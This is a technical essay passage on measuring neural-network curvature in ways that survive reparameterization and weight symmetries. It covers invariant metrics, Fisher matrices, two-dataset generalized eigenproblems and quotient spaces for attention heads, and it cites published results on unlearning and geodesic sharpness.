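| Change that preserves the function | Relative flatness of one layer | Pal and Rai's method |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting hidden units | Covered | Covered |
| Scaling a whole layer of ReLU units | Covered | Covered |
| Scaling single units that the layer feeds | Covered | Covered |
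| Scaling single units that feed the layer | Missed | Covered |
| Rotating the layer's inputs, where the architecture allows it | Covered | Outside its scope |
| Any invertible mixing of the layer's outputs, where allowed | Covered | Outside its scope |

The last two rows follow from the formula. Mixing the outputs multiplies $\mathbf{w}$ on the left, which does not affect the matrix $R$ on its right. Mixing the inputs changes the distribution of $R$ unless the mixing is a rotation or a uniform scaling.

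Normalisation layers break the rescaling symmetry, so Pal and Rai could apply their method only to the last layer of the ResNets. A transformer would need a new derivation for its own symmetries, and a diagonal $D$ would not be enough for value-output mixing.

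## Measuring curvature against a chosen metric

Pal and Rai's matrix $\Lambda$ is an example of a metric. Stating the metric answers the part of the objection that concerns changes of coordinates. It does less to address weight symmetries, because many metrics treat equivalent weights alike and still lead to different conclusions about which units matter most.

### Why a Hessian alone has no eigenvectors

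The Hessian $H$ is a bilinear form that takes two steps in the weights, $u$ and $w$, and returns the number $u^\top Hw$. When $u=w$, this number is the curvature along the step. Computing this number requires no rule for measuring lengths.

The eigenvector equation $Hu=\lambda u$ requires a metric. Its left side is the change in the gradient when the weights move by $u$, and its right side is a multiple of the step itself. These scale in opposite ways when units change. If we record one weight in thousandths, steps in that weight become 1,000 times larger as numbers, while the gradient with respect to it becomes 1,000 times smaller. A step and a gradient change that were parallel before will usually not be parallel afterwards. The blog post *The Invariance of the Hessian and Its Eigenvalues, Determinant, and Trace* describes this as a "type mismatch". Eigenvalues are defined for linear maps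 that turn a step into another step, but the Hessian turns a step into a change in the gradient.

A metric supplies the missing conversion. Write it as a positive-definite matrix $G$, so that the squared length of $u$ is $u^\top Gu$. (From here on, $G$ is the metric, not K-FAC's output-gradient matrix.) Then $Gu$ changes with the units in the same way as $Hu$, and we can compare them:

$$Hu=\lambda Gu,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad G^{-1}Hu=\lambda u .$$

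The eigenvalue is now the curvature per unit of squared length, $\lambda=u^\top Hu\,/\,u^\top Gu$.

Kristiadi and colleagues point out that researchers usually take $G$ to be the identity and omit it from the notation. This is harmless until the coordinates change. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, and the traces of the Hessian were about 1,532 and 1,930. Halving the numbers that record the SGD network's weights, without changing the network itself, raised its trace to 6,144, and doubling them lowered it to 384, so the choice of coordinates can make either optimizer appear to find the sharper minimum.

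### Eigenvalues under a change of coordinates

The remedy is to change the metric along with everything else. Let $\psi=\varphi(\theta)$ be the new coordinates and $J$ the matrix of first derivatives of $\varphi$, so that a step $u$ becomes $Ju$. At a minimum, the Hessian becomes $\hat H=J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}$. A step should have the same length in both descriptions, so the metric has to become $\hat G=J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$. Then

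$$\hat G^{-1}\hat H=\big(JG^{-1}J^\top\big)\big(J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}\big)=J\,\big(G^{-1}H\big)\,J^{-1}.$$

If $G^{-1}Hu=\lambda u$, the new matrix maps $Ju$ to $\lambda Ju$, so the eigenvalue is the same and the new eigenvector $Ju$ is the old step $u$ written in the new coordinates. For the halved weights, the Hessian and the metric both grow by a factor of 4, so the trace of $G^{-1}H$ does not change.

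Away from a minimum, Kristiadi and colleagues cancel the Hessian's extra gradient term by subtracting a correction that depends on how the metric varies from point to point. For the loss $L=\theta$, substituting $\theta=\psi^2$ changes the second derivative from 0 to 2. The default metric becomes $4\psi^2$ in the new coordinate, so the correction is $\frac{1}{\psi}\cdot 2\psi=2$. Subtracting it restores the original value of 0.

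A researcher who states a metric and transforms it consistently will find the same groups in any coordinates, which settles the objection for reparameterization in the strict sense. But the proof works for every metric, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Kristiadi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people can then choose a metric to match, for example, the optimizer they used. Plain gradient descent implies the identity metric, while Adam implies a metric built from its running average of squared gradients. Measured this way, Adam's minima are much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent.

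### Two points on one orbit

A weight symmetry maps one point to another where the metric is already defined, and the metric there need not match the one carried over from the first point by the symmetry. In the two-weight network, the top eigenvalue under the default metric is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Consistent changes of coordinates preserve both values, so they cannot remove the difference.

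In the coordinates $\alpha=\log a$ and $\beta=\log b$, the loss is $\tfrac12(e^{\alpha+\beta}-1)^2$, and its Hessian at every minimum is the $2\times2$ matrix of ones. The default metric becomes $\mathrm{diag}(a^2,b^2)$, so the Hessian's top eigenvalue relative to this metric is $1/a^2+1/b^2$. Because $ab=1$, this equals $a^2+b^2$, which again gives 2 and 100.01.

Someone who forgot to transform the metric, and used the identity in the logarithmic coordinates, would get 2 at every minimum. As a change of coordinates, that is a mistake. As a choice of metric, it is a good one, because measuring lengths by $d\alpha^2+d\beta^2$ means using

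$$\frac{da^2}{a^2}+\frac{db^2}{b^2},$$

and rescaling the weights leaves $da/a$ and $db/b$ unchanged.

In general, a metric is invariant under a linear symmetry $T$ if

$$G(T\theta)=T^{-\top}G(\theta)\,T^{-1}.$$

The proof above then applies with $T$ in place of $J$, so equivalent weights have the same eigenvalues, and the symmetry maps the eigenvectors at one setting of the weights to those at the other. The identity metric satisfies this condition only if $T$ is orthogonal, and rescaling is not orthogonal.

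*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) uses invariant metrics to build an optimizer that does not drift along orbits. For ReLU rescaling, it calls a metric on the logarithms of the layers' norms "the natural $G$-invariant metric", where $G$ is the symmetry group. For two single weights, this is the metric above. Whether the metric is the natural one matters little if the optimizer only has to respect the symmetry, but a ranking of units depends on which invariant metric is used.

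### Two invariant metrics with opposite rankings

Take a unit that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with a target product $m$ and an input variance $v$. Its loss is $\tfrac{v}{2}(ab-m)^2$, and at a minimum

$$H=v\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The metric $da^2/a^2+db^2/b^2$ measures proportional changes in the weights. Its matrix is $G=\mathrm{diag}(1/a^2,1/b^2)$, so both diagonal entries of $G^{-1}H$ are $va^2b^2=vm^2$. Since $G^{-1}H$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, that eigenvalue equals the trace, $2vm^2$.

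Another metric is $b^2\,da^2+a^2\,db^2$. Here $b\,da$ is the change in the product $ab$ from changing $a$, and $a\,db$ is the change from changing $b$. Rescaling multiplies $da$ and divides $b$ by the same factor, so this metric is also invariant. With this metric, both diagonal entries of $G^{-1}H$ are $v$, and the top eigenvalue is $2v$.

Neither result depends on how the product is split between $a$ and $b$. But consider two such units with uncorrelated inputs:

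| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Product $m$ | 3 | 1 |
| Input variance $v$ | 1 | 4 |
| Top eigenvalue, proportional metric | 18 | 8 |
| Top eigenvalue, product metric | 2 | 8 |
| Loss after deleting the unit, $vm^2/2$ | 4.5 | 2 |
| Loss after an error of 1 in the product, $v/2$ | 0.5 | 2 |

The first unit ranks higher under the proportional metric, which reflects that deleting it does more damage. It ranks lower under the product metric, which reflects that a fixed error in its product does less. The proportional metric therefore suits a researcher who plans to prune units, and the product metric suits one who wants to know how precisely the network must store each product. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) in effect uses the proportional metric, since its measure $w^\top Hw$ is the curvature along a proportional change in a neuron's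 incoming weights $w$.

Infinitely many other metrics are invariant, because multiplying the proportional metric by any positive function of $ab$ keeps it invariant. This divides the top eigenvalue by that function. The product metric uses the function $(ab)^2$. Since the function can take any positive values at $ab = 3$ and $ab = 1$, choosing a suitable one gives any desired ratio between the two units' top eigenvalues.

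If the inputs are correlated, the choice of metric also changes the groups. With a correlation of 0.5, the top eigenvector under the proportional metric changes the first unit's product about 6.4 times as much as the second's. Under the product metric, the top eigenvector changes the second unit's product about 3.3 times as much as the first's. Both results are the same for every rescaled copy, so each is canonical once the metric is stated, but invariance alone does not determine which metric to choose.

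### The Fisher matrix as a metric

The Fisher matrix seems to remove the need to choose a metric. It measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the model's predictions, so the function and the data determine the metric. It also follows the congruence rule, which makes it invariant under every weight symmetry. Statisticians have good reasons to use it, and several proposed measures of flatness rely on it.

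Kristiadi and colleagues caution that invariance is not one of its unique merits. Software that applies only the chain rule will correctly transform any matrix of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f^\top A\,J_f\big],$$

where $J_f$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and $A$ depends only on the outputs and labels. They also note that the Fisher matrix of a network with surplus parameters is singular, so it is not strictly a metric and has no inverse. Every direction along an orbit has length zero. One can work around this by ignoring the directions where the matrix vanishes, but a worse problem remains.

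At a minimum where $F=H$, the eigenvector equation becomes

$$Hu=\lambda Fu=\lambda Hu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad(1-\lambda)Hu=0 .$$

Because the method measures curvature in units of the same curvature, every direction $u$ outside the null directions is an eigenvector with $\lambda = 1$. The two units in the table both get this eigenvalue, so the method can no longer rank them or identify any groups.

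An imperfect fit does not help much. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) splits the Hessian of a training loss into a Gauss–Newton term, which contains only first derivatives of the outputs, and a term $R$ that comes from the remaining errors. For squared error and for the usual classification loss, the Gauss–Newton term is the Fisher matrix. Where the inverse exists,

$$F^{-1}H=I+F^{-1}R ,$$

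so any eigenvalue other than 1 reflects what the model has failed to fit. That could be useful for diagnosing errors, but it is a poor guide to the mechanisms the model has learned.

In practice, people damp the singular matrix by adding a small multiple of the identity. This restores a ranking, but only by bringing back the default metric. If $F=H$ and $h$ is an ordinary eigenvalue of $H$, the corresponding eigenvalue relative to $F+\mu I$ is $h/(h+\mu)$, with the same eigenvector, so the order doesn't change. With $\mu=1$, the top relative eigenvalue of the two-weight network is 0.67 at $(1,1)$ and 0.99 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so equivalent weights again give different values.

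### Comparing curvature on two datasets

The Fisher matrix fails to discriminate because it appears on both sides of the equation. Computing it on two different datasets, at the same weights, avoids this. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the two matrices and solve the generalized eigenproblem

$$F_1u=\lambda F_2u .$$

The eigenvalue is $\lambda=u^\top F_1u\,/\,u^\top F_2u$. To second order, it is the ratio of how much the step $u$ changes the model's predictions on the first dataset to how much it changes them on the second.

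Both matrices consist of products of first derivatives, so under any smooth, invertible change of weights each becomes $J^{-\top}F_iJ^{-1}$, at a minimum or anywhere else. Therefore

$$\hat F_1(Ju)=J^{-\top}F_1u=\lambda J^{-\top}F_2u=\lambda\hat F_2(Ju).$$

The calculation uses no separate metric, and its eigenvalues are unchanged by any reparameterization. They are also unchanged by any smooth weight symmetry, because networks related by the symmetry make the same predictions on both datasets.

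The inputs to the earlier two-unit network and to the copy with its second unit rescaled have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If these inputs are the first dataset, and the second dataset has the same variances but no correlation, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5 for both networks. In both, the top eigenvector also changes the responses to the two inputs equally, so rescaling no longer breaks up the group.

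The result is stable only for that pair of datasets. If $x_2$ has a variance of 9 in the second dataset, the top eigenvector changes the response to $x_1$ about 16.5 times as much as the response to $x_2$. The arbitrary choice is now the comparison data instead of the scale of the weights. This seems an improvement, because a researcher can state and defend a choice of data, whereas the scale of a hidden unit is usually an accident. Which directions matter more for arithmetic than for ordinary text, for example, is a question about the model.

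The ratio is infinite for a direction that changes predictions only on the first dataset, and undefined for one that changes them on neither. Replacing $F_2$ with $F_1+F_2$ turns $\lambda$ into $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and preserves the invariance. In the example, the eigenvalues become 0.6 and about 0.33. Directions along an orbit still have to be set aside, because they change predictions on neither dataset and their ratio remains undefined.

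Null directions also limit what an eigenvector can show, because adding one to an eigenvector gives another equally valid eigenvector. At $(1,1)$, adding 0.1 to $a$ has the same effect on the product as adding 0.1 to $b$, so no dataset can distinguish the two changes. The method therefore determines how each unit's contribution changes, but not how to divide that change between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Dividing it requires an additional convention, such as a metric on the quotient space.

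### Published uses outside interpretability

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, use nearly this eigenproblem for unlearning, which tries to make a language model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They leave the main model unchanged and train a small probe model to diverge from a small, frozen reference model on the data to forget. If the two small models disagree about a query, the reference model answers it instead of the main model. This is difficult because the queries to forget often resemble those to keep. For example, two queries in their test set each ask for the name of an author born in Tehran and differ mainly in the date of birth.

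They therefore look for updates $u$ that change predictions as much as possible on the data to forget, with a limit on the change for retained data. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

$$F_{\text{forget}}\,u=\lambda\,(F_{\text{retain}}+\mu I)\,u .$$

The algebra reduces to matrices whose size is the number of examples instead of the number of parameters. Finding the directions and training the probe took about three minutes.

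Xie and colleagues tested the directions by measuring how often a query to forget scored higher than a query to keep, where 0.5 is chance. When the task was to forget 10% of a set of questions about invented authors, the result was 0.960, compared with 0.478 for an alternative that only protected the directions common in retained activations. When the task was to forget 1%, the figures were 0.993 and 0.956. These results are good evidence that gradients from both datasets can isolate what is specific to one of them. They do not show how much the ratio itself helped, because the alternative also used activations instead of gradients and excluded directions instead of selecting them.

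The version used by Xie and colleagues is not invariant, because of its damping. They also use the observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model, but this does not affect invariance because the gradients still transform in the same way. To see the effect of damping, suppose two weights have forget entries of 4 and 3 and retain entries of 1 and 1, with no interaction between them, and set $\mu$ to the average retain entry. The scores are 2 and 1.5. If a symmetry multiplies the first weight by 10, its entries fall to 0.04 and 0.01, and the scores become about 0.08 and 1.99. Without damping, the scores would be 4 and 3 both times. Xie and colleagues also make the selected directions perpendicular under the default metric and project gradients onto them, which again depends on scale. They apply this method to low-rank adapters, whose two factors have a large mixing symmetry.

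Removing the damping alone would not work, because there are far fewer gradients than parameters. If all the gradients from both datasets are linearly independent, some directions affect only the first dataset, others affect only the second, and every defined ratio is zero or infinite. The ranking then collapses much as it did with a single Fisher matrix. An invariant version needs more data, fewer parameters, or a regularizer that transforms correctly, such as a third Fisher matrix from a broad dataset.

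Related ideas appear in other work on changing models:

- *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) compares the activation covariances of a new task and of the pretraining data, to find updates that help with the task at little cost in forgetting.
- *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) defines a "relative curvature matrix", $H_{\text{dyn}}^{-1}H_{\text{eval}}$, from the Hessian that drives training and the Hessian of the task used for evaluation. Part of its analysis assumes that all tasks share the same Hessian eigenvectors. Rescaling can break that condition even though the eigenvalues of the relative matrix stay the same.
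- *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (2024) compares the Fisher matrices of the training set and of the data to forget, to find the parameters that matter for forgetting. It notes that practical methods use only the diagonal. The ratio of two diagonal entries for the same weight survives rescaling, but not a symmetry that mixes weights.

None of these papers uses the eigenvectors to explain how a network works. The two-dataset eigenproblem seems to be untested as an interpretability method.

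### How it could apply to memorization

Bernstein and colleagues ran the closest experiments, computing Fisher matrices on different datasets but taking the ordinary eigenvectors of each matrix separately. For the network trained with wrong labels, the choice of dataset mattered most when they combined all the layers. In that case, only the top eigenvectors from correctly labelled images separated the true task from the memorized labels.

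They also measured how much each kind of image contributed to each eigenvector of the first layer. In the network that memorized noise images, photographs dominated the top eigenvectors and noise images the bottom ones. In the network that memorized wrong labels, correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum, so ordinary curvature gives little indication of which directions in that layer are used for the wrong labels. Solving the generalized problem finds the directions where the ratio is most extreme, so it could reveal a separation that the ordinary eigenvectors don't show, if one exists.

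Another of their experiments suggests why the second dataset matters. They computed the Fisher matrix of a single noise image and removed its top nine eigenvectors from the weights. Average accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for a single photograph lowered accuracy on new photographs only slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. The directions that were steep for one noise image evidently mattered to others too. Dividing by the curvature on those other images would favour directions specific to the chosen image.

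Their first layer would suit a direct test. In the standard version of that 20-layer network it has only 432 weights, so 500 noise images with ten classes could supply enough gradients to make damping unnecessary. Batch normalisation also removes the scale of each filter, which makes equivalent copies easy to produce. A researcher could solve the problem with noise images as the first dataset and photographs as the second, remove the directions with the largest ratios, and repeat this in rescaled copies. The removal has to avoid the default metric as well. With $F=F_1+F_2$, the amount of $u$ to subtract from the layer's weights $\theta$ is

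$$\frac{u^\top F\theta}{u^\top Fu},$$

which is the same in every rescaled copy.

K-FAC makes this practical for language models. If we approximate both Fisher matrices with K-FAC, the generalized problem splits into one for the input-activation matrices and another for the output-gradient matrices, and each component's score is the product of two ratios. Up-down rescaling changes the output-gradient matrices of both datasets by the same congruence, and folding in the normalisation gains does the same to the input matrices, so neither changes the scores. In the two-neuron example from the OLMo-2 edit, rescaling changed the curvature masses from 3 and 1 to 3 and 16. If the masses on a second dataset were 1 and 2, they would become 1 and 32, and the ratios between the datasets would stay at 3 and 0.5.

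This version would need examples of memorized text to compute the scores, whereas the original edit used them only to choose its settings. The eigenvectors also remain perpendicular, now with $F_2$ as the metric, so two mechanisms that overlap on the second dataset could still be blended in the same group.

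## Treating equivalent attention weights as one point

An invariant metric makes results at equivalent weights correspond, but it still treats those weights as separate points. A quotient space treats each orbit, or set of equivalent weights, as a single point. Attention heads are a good test of this idea because their mixing symmetries are much larger than the rescaling symmetry of a single unit.

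### The orbit of one head

Take a head whose query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, each have $n$ rows and $h$ columns. Its attention scores depend only on the product

$$M=W_QW_K^\top .$$

For any invertible $h\times h$ matrix $g$, the pairs $(W_Q,\,W_K)$ and $(W_Qg^{-1},\,W_Kg^\top)$ have the same product $M = W_QW_K^\top$. If the columns of each weight matrix are linearly independent, any two pairs with the same product are related by some $g$. Each orbit then corresponds to exactly one matrix $M$, and the quotient space is the set of all $n\times n$ matrices of rank $h$.

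With $n=768$ and $h=64$, the pair has 98,304 weights. Each orbit has 4,096 dimensions, which leaves 94,208 for the quotient. The redundancy is much greater in a layer with a single head as wide as the layer itself, where the two mixing symmetries make half the dimensions redundant, as da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek*. Splitting the same layer into 12 heads reduces the redundant share to one in 24.

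### Steps along and across the orbit

A small step along the orbit is called vertical. To find these steps, let $g=I+tZ$, where $t$ is small and $Z$ is any $h\times h$ matrix. To first order, the weights change by $t$ times

$$(-W_QZ,\;W_KZ^\top),$$

and the two effects on $M$ cancel. In the two-weight network, the vertical direction at $(a,b)$ is the flat direction $(a,-b)$.

A horizontal step is perpendicular to every vertical step, so finding one requires a metric. Given a metric, each small change in $M$ corresponds to exactly one horizontal step, called its horizontal lift. For example, to raise the product $ab$ from 1 to about 1.02 at $(1,1)$, we could add 0.02 to $a$, add 0.02 to $b$, or add 0.01 to each. Adding 0.01 to each is the shortest of these steps under the default metric, and it is the horizontal lift.

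The default metric does not give matching lifts at equivalent weights. In the two-weight network, the horizontal direction at each point is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and rescaling does not map the top eigenvector at one point to the top eigenvector at an equivalent point.

An invariant metric removes this mismatch, but two invariant metrics can still give different lifts. With $da^2/a^2+db^2/b^2$, a horizontal step changes both weights by the same proportion. With $da^2/a^2+4\,db^2/b^2$, which is also invariant, the proportional change in $a$ is four times that in $b$.

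### When the orbits form a smooth space

The orbits form a smooth space, meaning one that looks like ordinary flat space close up, if the symmetries act freely and properly. Acting freely means that no symmetry except the identity leaves any weight setting unchanged. Acting properly roughly means that if two sequences of weights are equivalent term by term and both converge, their limits are equivalent too.

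If the metric on the weights is also invariant, it induces a metric on the quotient. The length of a change in $M$ is the length of its horizontal lift, which is the same at every point on the orbit.

For a single head, independent columns are enough to meet both conditions. When we also allow permutations of whole heads, we have to exclude weights with two identical heads, because swapping those heads doesn't change the weights.

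Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, extend this picture to transformers with GeLU activations. "Gauge" is a physics term for a freedom to change a description without changing the thing described. A fiber bundle is a space made of orbits, called fibers, arranged over a quotient. Wang and Wang take their list of head-wise symmetries from a companion paper and find that these symmetries act freely and properly on a generic regular set of parameters. This supports the existence of a smooth quotient for typical weights, which is a claim about geometry, not mechanisms. They use the default metric to choose horizontal directions, so their lifts at equivalent weights need not match.

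*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent carries over to a transformer's quotient, provided that the symmetries act freely and properly and that the average step and the noise of training both have well-defined counterparts on the quotient.

A quotient can also help to recognise equivalent models. In *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, Wang and Wang relate two quantities that a transformer's symmetries leave unchanged, one from differential geometry and one from harmonic analysis. In tests on models with 4 to 24 heads, their theoretical bound held in 98.9% of cases, and the relation persisted through 10,000 training steps. Because a proved bound holds whenever its assumptions do, either an assumption or a numerical estimate must have failed in the other 1.1%. The method is a faster test of whether two models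 compute the same function, but it does not divide a model into parts.

### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Many current language models have smaller orbits than this. Rotary position encoding splits the $h$ coordinates of each query and key into $h/2$ planes. It rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each plane. The scores for tokens $t$ positions apart then depend on

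$$W_QR_tW_K^\top ,$$

where $R_t$ is the combined rotation. For matrices with independent columns, mixing by $g$ preserves these scores only if $g^{-1}R_tg=R_t$ for every $t$. Such a $g$ can rotate and stretch each plane separately but cannot mix planes. That gives two free numbers per plane, so for a head with 64 columns the query-key symmetry has 64 dimensions instead of 4,096.

This restriction helps interpretability. Since no symmetry mixes two planes, each plane is a well-defined part of the head, identified by its rotation speed. It is reasonable to ask how much a head relies on a particular plane, though the same question would make no sense for a single column of an ordinary query matrix. However, the product $M$ no longer fully describes the head, because two heads with the same $M$ can give different scores at nonzero distances.

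Grouped-query attention also shrinks the symmetry group, because four query heads that share a key matrix have one mixing symmetry between them instead of four. A query head can swap with another that shares its key matrix, but swapping it with any other head would pair it with the wrong keys.

### Measuring sharpness along geodesics

Da Silva and colleagues built their quotient to find out why sharpness predicts the generalization of transformers so poorly. An earlier quotient by Rangamani and colleagues covered only rescaling. The baseline in the new study is adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in the loss over all steps $\delta$ with

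$$\big\|\,\delta\odot|\theta|^{-1}\big\|\le\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is a chosen radius. Large weights can therefore move further than small ones. This compensates for rescaling individual weights but not for mixing the columns of a head.

The study uses two metrics that are invariant under every mixing. Write $X$ and $Y$ for small changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The squared length of the step is

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(W_Q^\top W_Q)^{-1}X^\top X+(W_K^\top W_K)^{-1}Y^\top Y\big]$$

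under one metric, and

$$\|XW_K^\top\|^2+\|W_QY^\top\|^2$$

under the other. For single weights, these are the proportional metric and the product metric that ranked two units in opposite orders, and the same names serve for the matrix versions. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing between such metrics to choosing a preconditioner.

Their measure, geodesic sharpness, replaces straight steps with geodesics, the paths that count as straight under the chosen metric. If $\gamma_\xi$ is the geodesic that starts at the trained weights with horizontal velocity $\xi$, the measure is

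$$S=\max_{\|\xi\|\le\rho}\big[L(\gamma_\xi(1))-L(\gamma_\xi(0))\big],$$

averaged over batches of data.

The two-weight network shows what the curved paths change. Start at $(1,1)$ and let both weights grow at an initial rate of 0.3:

| Path | Product at the end | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.69 | 0.24 |
| Geodesic of the proportional metric | 1.82 | 0.34 |
| Geodesic of the product metric | 1.60 | 0.18 |

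The Hessian predicts that the loss rises by 0.18 along all three paths. At a minimum of the loss, the paths agree to second order and differ only in how the loss behaves further away.

A geodesic becomes a straight line if only its first-order term is kept. With a suitable metric, geodesic sharpness then reduces to adaptive sharpness. In networks where rescaling is the only relevant symmetry, the proportional metric is suitable because its constraint on step length is the same as the one above.

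An invariant metric alone would give equivalent heads the same sharpness, even without curved paths, because a mixing symmetry is linear and maps straight lines to straight lines. But da Silva and colleagues report that the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalization. This suggests that their success depends partly on features of the loss that the Hessian does not capture, which makes it weaker evidence for conclusions drawn from Hessian eigenvectors.

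The exact geodesics for attention heads are unknown, so the study uses a second-order approximation. It uses the adaptive approach for the transformer's other layers. The product metric also takes less compute, because the horizontal part of a step has an explicit formula, while the proportional metric requires solving a matrix equation each time.

### Correlations with generalization

The researchers first checked the measure on diagonal linear networks, which amount to many two-weight networks side by side. Each coefficient is a product $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, so the geodesics have exact formulas. When the input features are orthonormal, sharpness under the proportional metric depends on the largest squared coefficient near the best fit, while sharpness under the product metric depends on the distance between the learned coefficients and the least-squares solution.

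They trained 50 such networks with 200 coefficients each, on data from a rule in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. They also tested 72 image classifiers and 35 language models, all published transformers. The image classifiers were fine-tuned on ImageNet from the same kind of CLIP vision transformer, with randomly chosen training settings. The language models were copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They computed sharpness on 2,048 training images and 1,024 training sentence pairs.

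The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the models in pairs. It is 1 if the sharper model in every pair has the larger generalization gap and $-1$ if the sharper model always has the smaller gap.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, proportional metric | Geodesic, product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 vision transformers | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
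| 35 BERT models | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Between two vision transformers, the sharper one had the smaller generalization gap about 70% of the time under adaptive sharpness and about 85% of the time under geodesic sharpness. For BERT, geodesic sharpness correlated with the gap, while adaptive sharpness had almost no correlation with it.

The measure's correlation with generalization differed in sign between model types, with sharper vision models generalizing better but flatter language models doing so. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's value as a predictor until someone can explain it.

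It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing symmetry. Each set of transformers started from closely related pretrained weights, and Kim's measurements on DistilBERT suggest that fine-tuning barely changes the balance between paired matrices. The models may therefore already have been at similar positions on their orbits, in which case the new measure did better because it measures something more relevant. Replacing each model with a randomly mixed copy and recomputing adaptive sharpness would help distinguish the two explanations.

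The experiments tested how well sharpness predicts generalization, not whether it can identify mechanisms. Geodesic sharpness gives one number for a whole model. The two metrics gave nearly the same correlation on vision transformers, but they might still pick out different groups of weights.

### Effective curvature in shallow networks

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, put a Hessian on the quotient itself. They study networks with one hidden layer,

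$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where scaling the input of $\sigma$ by a positive number $c$ scales its output by a fixed power of $c$, as ReLU and squaring both do. The symmetries are permutation and rescaling of the units. The theory covers a regular set of weights, where the only first-order changes that preserve the function are steps along the orbit.

Their metric comes from the network's outputs on $n$ training examples. The squared length of a step $u$ is

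$$g_\theta(u,u)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\big(Df_\theta(x_k)[u]\big)^2 ,$$

the mean squared first-order change in the outputs. This is zero along the orbit and positive across it. The effective Hessian is the Hessian of the loss as a function on the quotient, measured with this metric. Away from a critical point, it includes a correction for how the metric varies, so deleting the vertical directions from the ordinary Hessian is not enough.

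The quotient separates flatness that comes from symmetry, which Dong and Cheng call false flatness, from flatness in the function. In the earlier two-unit network, it removes the two zero eigenvalues that came from rescaling and keeps the two positive ones. This resolves an ambiguity in the counting claim, because any zero eigenvalue that remains on a quotient comes from a freedom that the chosen symmetries do not explain.

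The metric works less well for ranking and grouping. When the loss is half the mean squared error, the metric is the Fisher matrix, so every eigenvalue of the effective Hessian is again 1 at a perfect fit.

The metric also requires at least as many examples as the quotient has dimensions. With $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, the quotient has $md$ dimensions, but outputs on $n$ examples can distinguish at most $n$ of them. A network with 100 units and 50 inputs therefore needs at least 5,000 examples before any weights can satisfy the paper's condition. Heavily overparameterized networks have far more parameters than examples, so they cannot satisfy it.

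The numerical experiments use squaring as the activation function. The output is then $x^\top Sx$, with

$$S=\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^\top ,$$

so the symmetric matrix $S$ describes the function completely. Dong and Cheng report that flatness in the weights depended on the representation, and that curvature on the quotient gave a better account of the local training dynamics. When the data did not determine a unique solution, they found it most natural to describe training's preference among solutions in terms of $S$.

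These results concern a model with an unusually simple quotient, and the model has more symmetry than the general theorem allows. Moving $w_1$ by a small multiple of $a_2w_2$, and $w_2$ by the same multiple of $-a_1w_1$, leaves $S$ unchanged to first order but is not a rescaling. So no weights with two or more active units are regular in the theorem's sense. The example still works because it uses $S$ directly, which also removes this extra freedom.

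### Which parts of a head exist on the quotient

A quotient removes the arbitrary choice between equivalent weights, but the curvature still depends on the coordinates we choose for the quotient. In the two-weight network, the natural coordinate is $m=ab$, and the loss $\tfrac12(m-1)^2$ has a curvature of 1 at the minimum. The coordinate $s=m^3$ labels the same points, but the curvature there with respect to $s$ is $1/9$. The quotient construction gives no reason to prefer $m$ to $m^3$, so we still have to choose a metric.

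With more than one unit, the choice affects groups as well as numbers. For two units whose inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the Hessian for the products $(m_1,m_2)$ is the left-hand matrix below. Replacing $m_2$ by its cube gives the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.167\\0.167&0.111\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector of the left-hand matrix changes both products equally, while that of the right-hand matrix changes $m_1$ about 16.5 times as much as $m_2$. The group disappears, as it did when we rescaled the weights, even though no weight symmetry remains. We found earlier that invariance leaves many metrics to choose from, and the same is true on the quotient space.

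The choice of how to measure changes is easier to defend on the quotient, though, because the function depends directly on the products. For an attention head, one might measure changes in $M$ by the sum of their squared entries, as Kim's quotient score does for a head's value-output product. This measure still depends on how the model represents the head's input. Folding normalisation gains into the query and key matrices turns $M$ into $\Gamma M\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, and so rescales the entries. A quotient by mixing alone does not remove this freedom, so the group must also include the rescaling of gains.

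Whole heads are well defined on the quotient. Permuting them changes only their labels, so a researcher can match heads between two copies of a model and compare any quantity that depends only on the products of their weight matrices. The columns inside an ordinary head are not well defined there, for the same reason Kim gave for the pieces of a low-rank adapter.

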